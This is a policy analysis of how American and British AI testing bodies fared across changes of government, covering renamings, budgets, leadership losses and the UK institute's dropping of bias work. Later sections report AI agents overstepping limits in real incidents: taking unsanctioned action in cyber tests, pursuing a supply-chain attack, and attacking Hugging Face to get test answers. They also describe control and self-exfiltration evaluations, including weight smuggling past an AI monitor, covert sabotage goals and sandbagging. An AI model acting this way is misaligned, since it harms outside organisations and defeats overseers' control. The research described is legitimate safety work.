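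Trump's revocation of the AI order in January 2025 did not automatically end the screening framework, but the framework's status was uncertain when it was due to take effect. On May 5, Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace it within 90 days. He accused Biden of tolerating dangerous research on viruses, called for screening that the government could verify, and threatened violators with the loss of federal grants for up to five years. On paper, this policy was tougher and had a stronger security justification. But the deadline passed in August 2025 without a replacement, and agencies had meanwhile put the old requirement on hold.

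Both presidents wanted suppliers to screen orders, but the measure still stopped working after the presidency changed hands. The result was the same as if the new president had opposed screening, at least for the first months. The reduced White House staff probably contributed to the delay, since staff are needed to write a replacement framework and settle disagreements among the agencies that will apply it.

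### What decided the outcomes

| Program | Legal form | Money | Main setback | Immediate cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity orders | Executive orders | None of their own | Cuts to supplier rules, 2025 and 2026 | A new president's preferences |
| CISA | Permanent statute | About $3 billion a year | Loss of a third of its staff, 2025 | Buyouts and other departures |
| Cyber Safety Review Board | Executive order | None of its own | Loss of all its members, January 2025 | A department-wide instruction |
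| 2015 information sharing law | Statute with a sunset | Little needed | Two lapses, 2025 and 2026 | Expiry date |
| Chemical facility standards | Statute with a sunset | Tens of millions a year | Expiry, July 2023 | Expiry date and one objection |
| BioShield and BARDA | Statutes, some authorities temporary | About $1.8 billion in 2024 | Cancellation of vaccine projects, 2025 | A new health secretary's views |
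| White House pandemic office | Presidential decision, then statute from 2022 | A small staff budget | Closure in 2018, emptying in 2025 | A president who did not want it |
| DNA screening rules | Guidance, then a condition of federal grants | None of their own | On hold from 2025 | A replacement that never came |

The lapses of 2023 happened in the middle of a presidential term, and the expiry date of the information sharing law had been set ten years in advance. Framing that makes a program acceptable to the next president does not stop it from lapsing if Congress misses a deadline. This risk accumulates with each renewal. If Congress renewed a law on time nine times in ten, the law would have only about a 59 percent chance of getting through five renewals, even with no serious opponent. Sponsors of AI bills often accept a sunset clause to win votes. That may be sensible when the technology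 changes so quickly, but they should expect later renewals to be vulnerable to shutdowns and to individual senators.

Permanent statutes prevented abolition but did little to prevent decline. CISA and the pandemic office kept their legal existence while people left, and Congress struggled to stop this because it can fund a post but can't make an administration fill it or an expert stay. Congress was also late to respond to the losses at CISA. In September 2026 House Democrats proposed a law that would require the agency to assess whether it has enough people and report within a year of enactment, according to MeriTalk's *House Dems Introduce Bill to Assess CISA Workforce Gaps*. Congress can restore a budget with one vote, but a specialist who has left for a private company may not return, and one of the bill's sponsors has warned that officials' public attacks on the agency make a return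 less likely.

Small specialist offices seem especially vulnerable to staff departures. After a third of its staff left, CISA still had well over 2,000 people to continue patching, warnings and threat hunting. The pandemic office had perhaps twenty people, and its work ended when they left. Most government teams that study frontier AI are closer in size to the pandemic office.

Association with a political enemy explains much of what happened to these programs after January 2025, and in several cases it outweighed their national security framing. Trump had signed the law that created CISA and had overseen the Covid-19 vaccine program, but his second administration turned against CISA and mRNA research after his supporters came to associate the agency with election disputes and the research with public health mandates. Neither association existed when the programs began, so no initial framing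 could have prevented it. The technical cybersecurity guidance did not meet the same opposition, perhaps because it never dealt with a subject that voters argue about. AI testing could also avoid that opposition, but probably not for long if a testing body began judging what chatbots say about elections or vaccines.

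## The US AI testing centre under two presidents and three names

The Commerce Department's AI testing centre comes closer than any other American body to a direct test of the argument. Biden's officials created it to work on AI safety. Trump's officials kept it, dropped "safety" from its name and gave it a mandate focused on national security and innovation. It has always been part of NIST, and no statute has ever protected it.

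### A safety institute that already did security work

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in 2023. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* describes its aim as leading American work on AI safety and trust, including evaluating advanced models. The institute had no power to regulate, so it could test unreleased models only if companies agreed. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an unofficial online reference, dates both agreements to August of that year and mentions a joint British and American evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

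By the end of 2024 much of this work had an explicit national security purpose. In November the institute formed the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. Its first members, listed in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, came from the Defense Department, the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. They planned joint tests in nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, called trustworthy AI "a public safety and national security imperative".

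The announcement of the taskforce came two weeks after Trump won the election, so officials may have chosen some of the wording with him in mind. But the taskforce carried out instructions from a national security memorandum that Biden had issued before the vote. Trump's officials therefore inherited a body that was named for safety but already devoted a good part of its work to national security. Because the framing did not switch from safety to national security when the presidency changed hands, the case is a less clear comparison of the two than it looks.

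### The new name and Lutnick's complaint

Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at first used the word "safe". At an awards ceremony on May 27, 2025, he said that people wanted somewhere to ask "Is this a safe model?", and promised that the government would not regulate, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Two days later, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that the administration had picked a new name that still contained "safety". In an early draft of the press release, the body kept largely the same responsibilities.

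In June, Lutnick announced the new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). If Axios' two unnamed sources were right, officials had decided to keep the institute's work before they decided to drop the word "safety". That is evidence against the idea that the word itself endangered the institute, though the sources were describing a draft and nobody has explained why the name changed.

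Lutnick also complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". In the same statement, he told the center to test AI for national security risks. He did not specify which regulations he meant, and the institute had no power to issue any. He may have been thinking of the reporting duties in Order 14110. Whichever regulations he meant, a Republican cabinet member was treating national security as a Democratic pretext for regulation, which is how advocates of a security frame expected Republicans to treat safety.

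### The two mandates compared

The table compares Lutnick's list of tasks with the institute's earlier ones, taken from its original aims, Biden's October 2024 memorandum and the TRAINS announcement.

| | Before June 2025 | From June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | AI safety and trust | "Harnessing and securing" the potential of commercial AI |
| Role with companies | Main government contact for voluntary testing | Main government contact for voluntary testing and research |
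| Risks to test | National security and public safety, including nuclear, biological, chemical, cyber, infrastructure and military risks | National security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as" cyber, biological and chemical ones |
| Guidance | How developers should manage risks | How to measure and improve the security of AI systems, and help for industry with voluntary standards |
| Foreign rivals | Keep them from misusing American AI | Test their AI for back doors and foreign influence, and assess the state of international competition |
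| Other agencies | Joint testing through TRAINS | Joint evaluations with defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies |
| Other countries | Host the first meeting of a network of AI safety institutes | Guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation and secure US dominance of AI standards |

The centre's role with companies and its joint testing changed least. Biden's officials had justified both largely by national security, while "trust" and "public safety" disappeared from the mandate. A supporter of the security frame would predict this pattern. However, the surviving tasks were also the ones that companies had already accepted and that placed no duties on them, which could also explain why they survived.

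The biggest reversal was in the institute's role abroad, which changed from working with foreign counterparts on safety under Biden to a first duty of protecting American companies from foreign rules under Trump. The word "demonstrable" may also have narrowed the work, because it favors dangers that evaluators can already show in a test over those they expect from later systems. But "such as" leaves the list of risks open, and the center has since worked on risks outside it.

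### More companies and more tests

The center's testing expanded during the first year after the change. In May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it test their models, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements to fit the priorities in Trump's AI Action Plan. Anthropic renegotiated while in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk.

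*CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the agreements let evaluators test a model before and after its release. Companies often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards so that evaluators can measure what a model can do instead of how often it refuses. Some testing can take place in classified settings with specialists from the TRAINS taskforce, which had grown to more than ten agencies by then.

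The Commerce Department also said in May 2026 that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The total is hard to interpret because the department did not break it down by administration or separate short checks from long investigations. It does show that the center was still doing its main task sixteen months after Trump took office.

Some projects have continued under all three names. In February 2025, the centre, then still called the AI Safety Institute, announced a research agreement with the company Scale AI. The first result was a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses, which Scale released in October 2026. The government chose chemistry as the subject. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions. The models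 were right about half the time and usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dangerous.

Some of the center's recent work goes beyond misuse. In October 2026 the center, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued voluntary practices for handling AI agents that act without instruction and get around their operators' controls. Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists steps such as confirming containment before the agents resume work. An official who wanted the center to work only on enemies and weapons would probably have objected.

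### Two lost directors

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, became the center's director. He had moved across the country and given up Anthropic equity to take the job. The White House asked him to resign after four days. Tom's Hardware cites reporting by The Washington Post that officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the administration.

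His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, so his political background was much safer. He resigned in July after three months, and the administration did not explain why (NDTV, *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*), and the center still had no permanent director in November.

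The center's new mandate did not prevent the removal of its director, Burns, whom officials associated with a company they were fighting. CISA's security mission similarly did not protect it from the president's anger over the 2020 election. The center kept its agreement with the company, though, so the removal damaged its leadership but did not directly damage its testing.

### The halt to published assessments

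In June 2026, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told the center to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while agencies carried out a new executive order on AI testing. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources and reprinted by Hindustan Times, adds that the White House had already made the center take down its May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI. Evaluators continued to test models internally.

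Some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say over testing. They were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work that the center was already doing. A national security memorandum from the same month mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but left the center out. NDTV reports that in July the White House also did not name the center among the participants in Gold Eagle, the government's AI cybersecurity clearinghouse.

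This rivalry reveals a weakness that the argument for the security frame leaves out. A civilian standards agency is an obvious place for work on safety and trust, but if model testing is a matter of national security, security officials have a stronger claim to it. The security frame may therefore help the testing last while making the body that started it less likely to keep control.

The halt was not complete. On July 17, NIST (2026) released an evaluation of GLM-5.2, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated it as probably the most capable model of its kind at its release in June, and about as capable overall as an OpenAI model from the previous December. Officials may have made an exception for Chinese systems, or the instruction may have covered only some reports. By August members of Congress were asking why the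 center had stopped publishing its findings, and in November the Associated Press still described its research publication as halted.

When assessments stay secret, outsiders can't check the center's methods, compare its findings with a company's own claims, or tell whether officials ignored a warning. Publishing a test also gives legislators a reason to fund the next one. The center can still warn a company or another agency in private, but outsiders can't know how often it does so or what happens next.

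### A flat budget and a line to the White House

Congress gave the center $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Its funding therefore stayed flat under the new president, although the number of leading developers with testing agreements rose from two to five. Its British counterpart receives about eight times as much. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology director, told a House committee in July 2026 that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources". He explained that people who can evaluate AI models could easily earn more in private companies.

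By November the White House had also asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the Associated Press story carried by ABC News, quotes critics who feared that political appointees could alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. Others thought the arrangement might bring the center more influence and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about it. An informal arrangement leaves no order for Congress or a court to examine.

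### "Super intelligence" and the third name

On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. The order does not apply to statutes, and agencies need not rewrite older regulations, contracts or presidential orders. A week earlier, Trump had told the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

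Trump's order uses "super intelligence" for exactly the technologies that the existing statute defines as artificial intelligence, as the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* shows. A simple program that recommends films could count, although researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition for Congress to consider.

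NIST updated its main AI page the next day. The page, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), still lists the agency's AI Risk Management Framework under its old title. The testing center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its current mandate, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is nearly word for word the one from June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other notable changes remove references to a particular NIST laboratory.

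This renaming changed little besides the label, but the same president was in office before and after it, so it can't show how a label affects a new government. Neither of Trump's names for the centre contained the word "security". The administration listed national security among the centre's tasks but put innovation in the title.

### The bill to make the center permanent

The center still exists only because the executive branch wants it to. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who leads the House's work on AI, has been trying to change this since January 2026, when he announced plans for a bill. MeriTalk quotes him as saying it was "unhealthy" for every new administration to "spin up a brand-new agency". Kratsios supported establishing the center in law, though he wanted it to focus on technical standards.

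In June, Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of a much larger AI bill, which would have authorized $100 million a year for the center through fiscal year 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. They then split the draft into separate bills. The one on the center, H.R. 9363, would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032 and give the center a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

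The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on June 25. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to restore the $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. He did the same with a proposal to lift the cap on how many technical experts the center could hire. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the extra money.

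*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the committee's AI bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte said then that the pieces could be recombined for a vote in December. Any bill not passed before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will die, and its sponsors will have to start again under the new Democratic majorities.

A statute would protect the center from abolition, but a president could still neglect it, as happened with the White House pandemic office. Unless Congress wrote specific duties into the law to prevent this, a president could leave the center without a permanent director or keep its findings secret.

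### Survival in name and in function

The center counts as having survived in name under the definition used for the other programs. Its name has changed twice, but it is the same unit in the same agency, with some of the same agreements and projects.

| Function | Position in late 2026 compared with January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Access to companies' models | Stronger, with five leading developers instead of two |
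| Cooperation with other agencies on testing | Larger taskforce, but rivals for control |
| Guidance for developers | Continues, and covers agents that escape control |
| Published assessments of models | Largely halted since June 2026 |
| Leadership | No permanent director since July 2026 |
| Money | Unchanged at $10 million a year |
| Independence | Weaker, if the reports of White House supervision are right |

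The government still uses the center to test models, but the center is much less of a public source of information about them. The administration that gave the center its security mandate also did most of the damage, more than a year after the change of party. Anyone judging durability only by the handover would have recorded a success in May 2026 and missed what followed.

### How much the security frame explains

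The case for national security framing is that Trump revoked Order 14110 but kept the centre, whose best-developed work concerned national security. His officials kept its security tasks and removed most of the safety language from its mandate. The security framing probably made it easier for Republicans to defend the centre after Lutnick rewrote its purpose.

Industry support explains at least as much of the center's survival. OpenAI and Anthropic signed their first agreements with it when it was called the AI Safety Institute, so the later name can't have caused their support. Companies get one contact in the government and access to specialists with classified knowledge, and they give up little, because the tests are voluntary and carry no penalties. When the center was in trouble in June 2026, OpenAI publicly asked for it to have more resources and responsibilities, and had already talked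 to officials about preserving the center's power. A year earlier, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, by MacKenzie, quoted Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, attributing the survival of the core mission to support from lawmakers of both parties, industry groups and the public.

Its low cost also helped the centre survive, because a president gains almost nothing by closing an office that spends $10 million a year and regulates nobody. But the small budget also leaves the centre weak, since it has no large contractors to lobby for it and struggles to pay for the experts it needs.

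The House Science Committee members who unanimously approved a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" also voted 29 to 0 for a shared computing resource to help researchers and students build "safe and trustworthy AI". Most of the other bills that day also passed without opposition, including some on education and on documenting AI models. Members of both parties seemed willing to support modest, voluntary AI programs under several descriptions, so the unanimous vote for the center is weak evidence for the security frame.

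If Congress made testing compulsory, it would be easier to tell these explanations apart. Testing would become more of a burden for the companies that now defend the center, which would give them a reason to oppose it. The center would then have to use its national security mandate to win a new president's support without their help.

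## The UK institute's change from safety to security, and what left its remit

The history of Britain's AI institute is easier to interpret than that of the American center because the government and the institute's name changed at different times. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Labour kept the institute and its name when it came to power in July 2024, then renamed it the AI Security Institute seven months later, in February 2025.

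### Seven months under Labour as a safety institute

The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that Sunak's government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology promised to keep funding the institute for the rest of the decade, provided it could show that it still needed the money. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes the institute as a directorate of the department, so Labour ministers could presumably have closed it without asking Parliament.

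The UK institute's blog shows that it was still publishing as the AI Safety Institute in November and December 2024. Its posts from those months included tests of new Anthropic and OpenAI models that it ran with its American counterpart.

The institute survived a change of governing party while "safety" was still in its name, which counts against the argument for a security frame, since the later name can't explain its survival. The institute's work did include security from the start. The 2023 plan listed cyberattacks and weapons among its main concerns, and DSIT promised to draw on experts from the defense and national security community. A supporter of the security frame could credit that work, but the same plan covered bias and discrimination, and Labour accepted the institute without first removing those subjects. The handover was a milder test than Trump's return to the White House,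 though, because Labour doesn't seem to have regarded AI safety as a Conservative cause.

The timing of the name change suggests it was partly meant for the US government. Labour announced it less than four weeks after Trump took office, and in the same week that Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration on AI. Ministers may have wanted to stay close to Washington, although the minister responsible gave other reasons. If they did, the security framing served to protect the institute's relations with a foreign government, which is a different benefit from protecting the institute against the next British government.

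### What the minister changed

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name in a speech on February 14 (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). He concentrated on harms already happening, such as a $25 million theft by criminals who used live deepfakes to impersonate bank officials on a video call. He said the institute's researchers had found ways around the safeguards of every model they tested. He argued that security would help the economy because businesses would adopt AI only if they trusted it. He also thought the new name matched what most people would expect such an institute to do, but cited no evidence of public opinion.

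Ten days later, Kyle (2025) described the institute's partners in a letter to the House of Commons science committee. The institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, to assess scientific abilities that could help people make weapons. It would also build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, to study how people use AI for crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

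AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, published that May, describes how the criminal misuse team tests models. Researchers and government partners wrote requests for help with crimes, such as embezzling from an employer without getting caught. They gave many rewordings of these requests to a range of models and used another AI model to grade each reply as a refusal, substantial help or insubstantial help. The tests covered only text and single replies, so they could miss help that a criminal might get over a long conversation.

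The UK government also said in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the announcement that accompanied the speech, that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Yet the same announcement quoted Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change". Both statements could be true only if the institute had not been working on bias before.

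### The critics and the government's reply

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had removed bias from the UK institute's scope. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that he thought it was unclear whether anyone else would deal with harms the government had promised to address. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting the problem could turn the public against the technology. In 2023, DSIT had said that the new institute's research on AI's effects on society would build on the work of organizations including his.

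Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, was more concerned about the data companies use to train their models. He said that if the government stopped asking about that data, it would leave the decisions to the most powerful internet platforms, out of public view.

Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, welcomed the possibility that the UK institute would examine the risks of using frontier AI for defense. But she feared that evaluators would check these systems superficially and approve them before they were ready, and she wanted the evaluators to be independent of the companies. This objection would stand even if the government were right about bias.

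A DSIT spokesperson told UKTN, a technology news site, that bias and freedom of speech "have never been priorities for the Institute". In *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) likewise said that the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". He added that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance (ways to check that organizations use AI responsibly).

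### Whether bias had ever been a priority

DSIT's 2023 plan contradicts its spokesperson. The plan set four priorities for the institute's early evaluations: dual-use capabilities, societal impacts, the safety and security of AI systems, and loss of control. Under societal impacts, DSIT listed biased outputs, systemic discrimination and harm to privacy. It also suggested that the institute might build tools to check training data for bias, an idea the UK government promoted at the launch in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Sunak had said that the institute would explore "all the risks", from social harms like bias and misinformation to the most extreme dangers. The spokesperson's claim about freedom of speech has more support, because the four priorities did not include it, though they did include disinformation and effects on democracy.

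The reply more accurately describes what the institute did. None of the 25 posts on its blog between February 2024 and the change of name mentions bias or discrimination in its title or summary. The first model tests the institute described in detail, in May 2024, covered cyber, chemical and biological abilities, the skills of AI agents, and safeguards. Researchers may have studied bias without announcing it on the blog, but Labour probably removed a commitment that the institute had done little to carry out.

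| Subject | DSIT's plan, November 2023 | Research agenda, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and weapons | Priority | Priority |
| Other crime | Mentioned briefly | New team with the Home Office |
| Loss of control | Priority | Priority, with separate research on control and alignment |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Part of societal impacts | A research area of its own |
| Jobs and the economy | Not among the evaluation priorities | Part of new research on societal resilience |
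| Privacy | Part of societal impacts | Not among the research areas |
| Bias and discrimination | Part of societal impacts | Not among the research areas |

### Whether another body took over the work

Kyle named two efforts outside the institute to address bias, but he presented both as things his department was already doing, so naming them was not evidence of additional work. He did not say that either would receive staff or money from the institute, or that either would test frontier models for discrimination before their release. The institute was unusually well placed to run such tests because the leading companies gave it early access to their models.

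The department's budget shows no transfer either. DSIT's (2025) research spending plans to 2030 include a line for the AI Security Institute but none for the Fairness Innovation Challenge or AI assurance. Money for these could come through a larger body in the table, such as the national research funding agency, or from the roughly £3 billion that DSIT had not yet allocated in detail. The government may therefore have been dealing with bias elsewhere, as it claimed, but it did not show that anyone had replaced the work the institute had promised to do.

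### Misalignment research after the change of name

The change to security removed bias from the institute's remit, but Kyle left room for misalignment research. In Munich he said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", and in his letter he warned that risks might come "from the models themselves". A month later, AISI's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* included developers losing control of highly intelligent systems among the dangers the institute was working on.

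The May 2025 research agenda went much further, with detailed plans for three kinds of work on the problem. The institute's autonomous systems team measures whether models have the abilities needed to escape human control. The team had built 50 tasks to test whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one, the model has to smuggle out model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, while completing a legitimate task and avoiding detection by another AI.

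The control team assumes that a model may be working against its operators and studies whether the operators could still stop it. Its researchers give an AI agent an ordinary job, such as writing code, and a secret second goal, such as sabotaging safety research. They then test whether the monitoring catches the agent. The institute released an early version of ControlArena, its software for these experiments, for others to use.

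Alignment research tries to produce models that would not attempt such things. The institute focused on honesty because a deceptive system could hide the information people need to judge whether it is safe. One method it wanted to improve was debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a human judge can assess claims too complex to check directly. The agenda explicitly covers systems far more capable than people, a very different concern from the fraud and deepfakes in Kyle's speech.

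The institute also published more on misalignment, control and human oversight after February 2025. By a rough count of titles and summaries, these were the main subject of about 18 of the 72 blog posts between March 2025 and October 2026, compared with one or two of the 25 before the change of name. The later posts include tests of whether Anthropic's models were misaligned and whether recent models would sabotage safety research. The count is only a crude measure of effort, because posts differ greatly in importance. It also doesn't show that the security name helped. The institute had already announced a series of projects on loss of control in August 2024, and models became much better at acting on their own, which would have drawn researchers to the subject under any name.

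Longer publications followed the same pattern. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 has chapters on loss of control and societal impacts. AISI reported that models could by then complete hour-long software tasks more than 40 percent of the time, up from less than 5 percent in late 2023. In *Our 2025 year in review*, the director, Beaumont (2025), wrote that the team had tested more than 30 advanced models and was trying out ways to detect sandbagging, where a model hides its abilities during a test. He praised the institute's "clearer, more focused remit", which evidently still included misalignment.

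In 2026, during one of the institute's routine cyber tests, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. The institute disclosed the incident and in October published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that others rely on. Evaluators who had set out to measure how useful AI would be to hackers ended up investigating an alignment failure. Cyber misuse and alignment are hard to separate once models act on their own, which helps explain how an institute with a security mandate could keep working on both.

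### Who paid for the research

The institute also pays outside researchers through the Alignment Project, a fund it launched in summer 2025, after its name change. The fund offers up to £1 million per project. By February 2026 it had reached £27 million and awarded its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

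British taxpayers provided only part of this money. The rest came from other governments, charities and companies, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, about a fifth of the total. The institute therefore runs a research fund that partly depends on OpenAI, whose models it also tests. This is close to what Khlaaf warned about, but the security mandate didn't create the dependence. Under the 2023 plan, the institute already relied on companies to provide their models voluntarily and considered borrowing their staff.

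The security name did more to protect the institute's budget than to increase it. The budget stayed roughly flat at first. DSIT allotted £66 million for the financial year 2025–26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, to "maintain current operations". Inflation would reduce the value of that sum every year, while the department's total research budget was due to grow faster than prices. The figures don't separate misalignment from other research, so they don't show which work would lose funding in real terms.

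In October 2026, under Prime Minister Andy Burnham, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million, equal to half of what DSIT had planned for the four years from April 2026. The security frame may have helped, since the package also included large sums for biosecurity and cyber defense, but the institute had already had that frame for twenty months, and what had changed was the news about AI. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connects the increase to incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models had got out of hand during testing. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies had shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

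### The harms a security mandate keeps and those it drops

Several everyday harms stayed within the institute's remit because it could describe them as dangers to the whole country. Its researchers study emotional dependence on chatbots and AI's power to persuade, partly because widespread manipulation could cause "large-scale social instability". One of their persuasion studies, published in *Science*, had more than 76,000 participants. In September 2025 they published work on whether chatbots inform or mislead voters, a subject close to the arguments about speech that Kyle wanted the institute to avoid.

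Labor also remained part of the institute's work. The 2025 agenda added "threats to economic stability from changes in the labour market" to the risks the institute would track, and in February 2026 the institute published a pilot study of how much AI raises productivity in common workplace tasks. These projects study economic effects and would not show whether the software that sets a warehouse worker's shifts treats her fairly. Besides the extra money for the institute, the Treasury's October package included £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs and industry.

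Discrimination was the clearest loss from the institute's remit. A hiring system that rejects qualified applicants because of their ethnicity harms each of them, but it is not an attack on the country, and many of the applicants may never find out. The institute could perhaps have covered this in its research on societal resilience, since widespread discrimination can also damage trust in public institutions. But Kyle ruled bias out, four months before the Trump administration dropped "trust" and "public safety" from the American center's mandate. A center-left government and a Republican one both narrowed their institutes when they adopted security language.

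Advocates in Britain mainly concerned with misalignment lost little from the change, at least up to late 2026. But those who wanted the government to test frontier models for discrimination lost the institute's commitment to do so, and the institute's survival does not help them.

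## Loss of control and misalignment presented as security threats

Britain's AI Security Institute kept its misalignment research under a security mandate because ministers allowed it to. Members of the US Congress who want a law on misalignment have to define it in advance, and it is hard to define as a security threat.

Security officials usually start by asking who might attack, what they want and what they can do, and then try to deter, block or catch them. If a domestic company builds a misaligned model in good faith, officials have nobody to investigate. Sanctions and prison sentences don't deter software, and an intelligence agency that watches foreign laboratories won't find a problem in a domestic one. Guarding the model doesn't solve the problem either, because a company could prevent any foreign agency from stealing its model and still be running one that pursues aims its developers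 never intended.

### Four ways to make the danger fit

Advocates can get around this by comparing an uncontrolled AI system to something security officials already know how to handle. The choice matters because each comparison supports different measures.

An AI agent that breaks out of its test environment and enters another company's network acts like a human intruder, and the victim needs much the same defenses. Presenting loss of control this way supports secure test environments, incident reporting and legal liability. Crowell & Moring list a bill by Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Chris Murphy that would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking. They also mention the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have NIST write standards for using agents securely, with several layers of protection. Such measures can limit the damage, but they don't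 by themselves reveal why an agent attacked.

Security agencies also worry about insiders, the employees and contractors who abuse their access. A model that writes a company's code has similar access. Treating it as a possible insider is a reason to limit its permissions, monitor it closely, and test whether it deceives its operators. The UK institute's control team works this way. This comparison probably suits misalignment best, because counterintelligence officers expect a spy to behave normally for years. But they also depend on background checks and the fear of punishment, and neither works on a model.

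Armed forces have a more practical reason to care about misalignment, because a weapon or planning system that departs from its orders can kill the wrong people. Advocates can therefore present misalignment as unreliable equipment and ask the government to test AI before buying it. Such testing may not be possible soon. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed federal framework that includes a "procurement gate" and points out that the framework's main requirements depend on methods nobody has developed yet, including ways to measure loss of control. Testing before purchase would also miss any model the government doesn't buy.

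The last comparison is with an emergency such as a pandemic, where officials need to be able to respond whatever the cause. *AI Emergency Preparedness* took this approach in 2024, supporting response plans and a legal power to stop a model. In May 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel backed an amendment to a British cybersecurity bill that would let the government turn off data centers and AI models in a dire emergency. According to Computer Weekly, the founder of the campaign group Control AI defended the idea on grounds of sovereignty and national security. Officials can use an emergency power without understanding why a model is misbehaving, but only after somebody notices the emergency.

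### The Hugging Face intrusion

The comparison with an intruder gained a real example in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reported that the models were trying to get the test's answers. OpenAI published its own investigation in August, as did the AI research groups METR and Redwood Research. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored. On either account, no outside attacker had directed the models, so this was a case of misalignment rather than misuse.

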